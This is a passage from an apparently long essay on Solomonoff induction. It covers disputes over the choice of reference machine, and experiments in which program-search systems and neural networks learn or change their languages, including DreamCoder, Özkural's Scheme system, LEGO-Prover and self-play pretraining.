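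A simple example shows how this can happen. Ann is certain that a coin is fair. Ben thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that it always lands 0. After twenty 0s, Ben is more than 99.999% sure that every later toss will be 0, and each further 0 makes him surer. Ann still gives the next toss even odds and considers an endless run of 0s impossible.

Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about what is impossible. But they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which is the kind of assumption the method was supposed to avoid. Agreeing on a single machine doesn't help either, because two ways of approximating the same machine can still disagree about what is impossible. A defender might say that the real prior is the incomputable one and that approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth doubts that any physical agent can hold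 an incomputable prior, since such an agent can act only on what it can compute.

Accepting subjectivity answers half of this argument. Solomonoff does not need people with different machines to agree eventually, because he thinks the differences between their machines reflect what they know. Neth himself says that the argument raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who treat a prior as a statement of personal belief.

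The other half still applies, because Solomonoff relies on completeness to correct prior knowledge that turns out to be wrong, and no computable predictor is complete. He replies in the 2009 chapter that practical work requires an estimate of future error and good ways to search for models and compare them, but doesn't require knowing how close an approximation is to the ideal. He says that one can get the estimate by testing models on held-back data, and that with enough search time the error will become as small as possible.

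That last guarantee depends on having unlimited time before each prediction. A real program has to answer before the next symbol arrives. If a fixed rule sets how long it may search at each step, the program is a computable predictor, and there is some computable sequence that it will keep predicting badly forever. Testing on held-back data may well reveal that the built-in knowledge was bad, but the program is not guaranteed to recover in every case.

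### What sets Solomonoff apart from other subjective Bayesians

Sterkenburg contrasts Solomonoff's theory with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rational people keep their beliefs consistent with the laws of probability and update them on evidence, but they may start from any prior. A prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, so no prior is universal.

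Solomonoff agrees with much of this. He calls algorithmic probability "very subjective" and says the same of all Bayesian systems. But he adds a rule that every source a program can describe must start with some positive probability. Savage's view lets Ann be certain that the coin is fair. Under Solomonoff's rule, she can be 99.99% sure, but she must give some probability to the coin always landing 0.

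The obvious justification for the rule is that the world's data come from computable sources, but Sterkenburg finds this hard to evaluate. Özkural defends it by arguing from physics that a finite region with finite energy has finite entropy, so a program can describe its statistics. I don't think this follows. A coin toss has at most one bit of entropy, but the coin's bias could be a number that no program can compute. This gap matters little, though. Rathmanner and Hutter note that there are computable biases as close as one likes to any incomputable one, and that the ideal predictor does nearly as well as any computable Bayesian mixture even when the source is incomputable.

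Sterkenburg also examines a justification that assumes nothing about the source of the data. On every sequence, a mixture of all computable predictors does at most a fixed amount worse than each of them, so it succeeds wherever any computable method does. He compares this to Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will work if anything will. But the mixture is not computable, so nobody can use it.

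No running program can fully implement Solomonoff's rule either, but a designer can follow it as far as computing time allows by giving favored models shorter codes and keeping the others available.

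## Programs that change their language as they learn

A real program has to find a good model before it can predict with it, and the search takes time. Building experience into the language could shorten this search, a benefit that theorems about ideal prediction leave out. Solomonoff's last paper proposes a learning system based on this idea.

The system works through a sequence of problems. Each problem gives some inputs and their outputs, and the system looks for a function that turns one into the other. It writes candidate functions in a language such as Lisp, one symbol at a time. Before the system has solved any problems, each of the k symbols that the grammar allows at a given point has probability 1/k. Solomonoff calls these probabilities the guiding probability distribution, since they determine which candidates the system tries first. After solving a problem, the system compresses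 the solution together with the earlier ones. The compressor predicts each symbol from the symbols before it, so its predictions can serve as the new probabilities. A function that appears in many old solutions becomes a likely choice for the next one.

This is an easier substitute for the exact update from M to M′, but it still amounts to changing the reference machine. That follows from Sterkenburg's result about replacing the fair coin, which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) proved independently in *Learning Universal Predictors*.

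Solomonoff tests the candidates with Levin search, which gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. If a solution takes time t to test and has probability p, finding it takes about t/p. In his example, t is 10⁻⁶ seconds and p is 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If experience with earlier problems halves the length of the solution's code, p rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds.

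The paper calculates this result and reports no experiment. The twofold compression is Solomonoff's guess. He started from a compressor that had shrunk a 71-kilobyte Lisp file by a factor of 6.33, noted that much of this came from long function names, and estimated that a factor of two or perhaps three would remain without them. The result is very sensitive to this guess. If the code shrinks by only a quarter, p rises to 10⁻¹² and the search takes over 11 days.

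Each extra bit of program length doubles the search time, so the choice of language matters far more to a searching program than to an ideal predictor. Schmidhuber (2004) estimates in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits of physics, might need less than a minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but that 300-bit programs of this kind will remain impossible to find for centuries. Experiments on learned languages therefore mostly provide evidence about search with limited time. They don't test ideal algorithmic probability, which no program can compute and which ignores search time.

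### Early experiments

Solomonoff's paper cites Schmidhuber's solver as similar to his own design. Schmidhuber tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a short recursive program can produce it for any n. Starting with about 70 instructions, the solver could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer.

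Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing n 1s followed by n 2s, for every n up to 30. It solved all of these in about 0.3 days and found a program for any number of disks two to three days later. That program begins with three instructions that raise the probability of the instructions used in the earlier solution. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster. He calculated the speedup from the programs' probabilities rather than measuring it, because the untrained search would have taken several years.

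The solver's designer also raised the probabilities of the instructions specific to each task by hand. Schmidhuber points out that, with hindsight, one could keep only the seven instructions the Hanoi program needs. The solver could then handle ten disks in under an hour without training, but its language would no longer be universal. He presents the experiments as evidence about the initial bias in a programming language. This is close to Solomonoff's point about reference machines, but Schmidhuber does not offer them as a test of it.

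In *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, Özkural (2011) writes that "after every solution we are implicitly modifying the reference machine". His system searches for programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. After it solves a problem, it raises the probabilities of the grammar rules that the solution used. It also adds the solution to the language, along with outlines of its parts and any fragments that recur across solutions. Özkural ran two sequences of problems with and without these updates.

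| Problems | Seconds without updates | Seconds with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting three functions | 17 | 10 |
| Six arithmetic and logic functions | 7,150 | 245 |
| Fourth power (one of the six) | about 1,760 | 6.5 |
| XOR (one of the six) | 1,849 | 4.2 |

The fourth-power program reuses the squaring function from the first problem. Özkural chose problems whose solutions build on one another and did not test a sequence of unrelated ones, so these gains are closer to a best case than to an average. They are also smaller than t/p would suggest. By that formula, solving XOR should have become about 22,000 times faster, but it became about 440 times faster, partly because even the easiest problem took about 2.5 seconds. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), Özkural says that the gains confirmed Solomonoff's proposals for incremental learning, but that such learning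 is useless if updating the language takes most of the time.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on a larger scale in *DreamCoder*. The system alternates between solving problems and looking for code that its solutions share, which it turns into new functions. It adds a function when doing so shortens the combined description of the language and the solutions. It also trains a neural network to guess which functions a new problem will need. With ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems that it had not trained on before learning, and 79.6% afterward.

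That gain combines the effects of the learned language and the trained network, so Ellis and colleagues also tested versions without one or the other. The full system solved the most new problems in every domain. In drawing pictures and building block towers, it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60%. The learned language therefore contributed a good deal, although it worked best with the network.

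Ellis and colleagues write that the programming language "specifies the hypothesis space and prior for learning", which is nearly Solomonoff's view of the reference machine. But they and others who study learned libraries of functions were working on program synthesis, and did not design their experiments to test his claim.

### When a learned language gets in the way

Adding functions to a language makes some programs shorter, but it also gives the search more options at every step. Suppose a language has 10 equally likely functions and a task needs a program of 8 calls. There are 10⁸, or 100 million, programs of that length. If 10 new functions cut the program to 5 calls, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, to consider. If the new functions don't help with the task, there are 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, which is 256 times the original number.

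In the coin example, every other hypothesis lost only one bit under machine N. Here the new functions take half the probability at each of 8 choices, so a program that doesn't use them loses 8 bits. Giving the new functions a sixteenth of the probability at each choice would reduce the loss to about 0.75 bits and make the search only 1.7 times longer. A cautious designer can still give new functions a small probability, but the loss grows with the length of the program.

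*Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) measured this problem with a learner that added every program it found to its vocabulary. When the tasks were building Lego structures, its performance got much worse after 12,000 tasks, and by 20,000 it solved only about 80%. A version that dropped duplicate programs solved all of them and was three times as fast. On robot-planning tasks, keeping every program did almost no harm, because the learner could nearly always reuse an old one. *AbstractBeam* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in another program-writing system, where learned functions helped overall but unused ones could cancel the benefit.

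Removing duplicates is fairly safe because it doesn't make any program impossible to express. In a related approach, *VeriBase* (2026) merges groups of overlapping definitions in libraries of theorems for checking software. Deciding which of several distinct functions to drop is harder. Cropper also tried a version that estimated whether each function was useful enough to justify the extra search it required, but it rarely dropped any and did no better than keeping them all.

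A language that fits past problems well can still fit future ones badly. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had people and programs build patterns on a grid and save useful pieces for later. A search that saved nothing reached its computing limit by the seventh pattern in one sequence and the ninth in another. A DreamCoder-style method, which saved the pieces that best shortened past solutions, finished both sequences.

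In the first sequence, each pattern extended an earlier one, and the compression method chose pieces almost as useful as the best choices in hindsight. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, and each new group brought a new component. The pieces that people most often saved in this sequence would have shortened it more than those saved by the compression method or by GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. This suggests that people anticipated which pieces would be useful for the next patterns, although Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a program that does so. In principle, Solomonoff's exact update could also do this because it conditions on the order of the problems as well as on their solutions, whereas a library that only counts past savings could not.

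### Libraries written by language models

Some newer systems ask a language model to write reusable functions or lemmas and put the relevant ones in the prompt for later problems. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two such systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, and found that they hardly ever reused these functions or lemmas. The reported gains seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers.

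*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), by the same researchers, examines LEGO-Prover more closely. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the system produced 189 successful proofs over three runs. Thirteen contained a lemma copied from the library, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. With the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the test problems, while a simpler method without a library solved 35.9%. With the larger GPT-4o, on a fifth of the problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts. But LEGO-Prover's attempts used about six times as much computation, and when both methods had the same amount, it solved 23.8% to the simpler method's 23.1%.

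These results show that storing old work is not enough if later problems don't need it. They are weaker evidence against learned languages in general, because LEGO-Prover doesn't change the underlying model, which already has a lot of mathematical knowledge. Newer models might also write better lemmas, but showing that the library caused any improvement would still require the same comparison with equal computation.

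Giving a program its experience as data, instead of building it into the program's language, can also narrow the search. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that AI agents made smaller and smaller changes to their code as the record of their session grew. On one task, agents that restarted without the record made changes with a median size of 40 lines over their first ten proposals, compared with 6 lines for agents that continued with it, and got better results.

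### Networks trained on a universal machine

One can train a neural network to predict the output of many random programs instead of searching for a program each time. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with a universal language of seven instructions. Their networks did slightly better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) found that training on random computation also helps a network predict simple real-world data. Such networks only approximate the ideal predictor, however much data they get. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* attributes this to their limited size and imperfect training.

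Grau-Moya and colleagues connect their theorem to the choice of reference machine. They would prefer probabilities that favor programs relevant to human tasks, and the theorem allows this without giving up universality. Changing how they sampled programs made "interesting" ones 137 times as common. But they did not compare networks trained with different reference machines, which would have tested Solomonoff's claim more directly.

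Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, came closer. They kept one universal language and compared two ways of choosing programs in it. One used fixed probabilities that favored short programs, which they describe as a Solomonoff-style prior. In the other, one network learned to write programs whose output was useful for training another. Cowsik and colleagues don't describe this as changing the reference machine, but Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem implies that learning new program probabilities amounts to that, provided that every program remains possible.

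Neither method used natural data for training. When Cowsik and colleagues tested the networks on text, images, music and speech, the networks trained with the fixed probabilities improved much more slowly as computing power increased. By round 512 of training, the program-writing network had produced programs for geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared in a sample of 164 million programs drawn with the fixed probabilities.

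Part of the advantage could come from giving the learner suitable material at each stage, which a fixed reference machine would not do. A further experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks from scratch on fixed collections of programs, and the networks predicted text, audio and images better when the collections included programs from later in training. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to large models.

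The system had seen no facts about the world, so its learned probabilities contained none. Solomonoff was mainly interested in knowledge of the problem at hand, and a third method in the same study is more relevant to that. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on sequences from hand-designed grammars, which have the kind of nested structure found in language. These networks did better than the self-taught ones on text and code, but much worse on images, music and speech. The grammars are not universal, so they lack completeness, but the results match Solomonoff's 2003 remark that each domain usually needs its own distribution.
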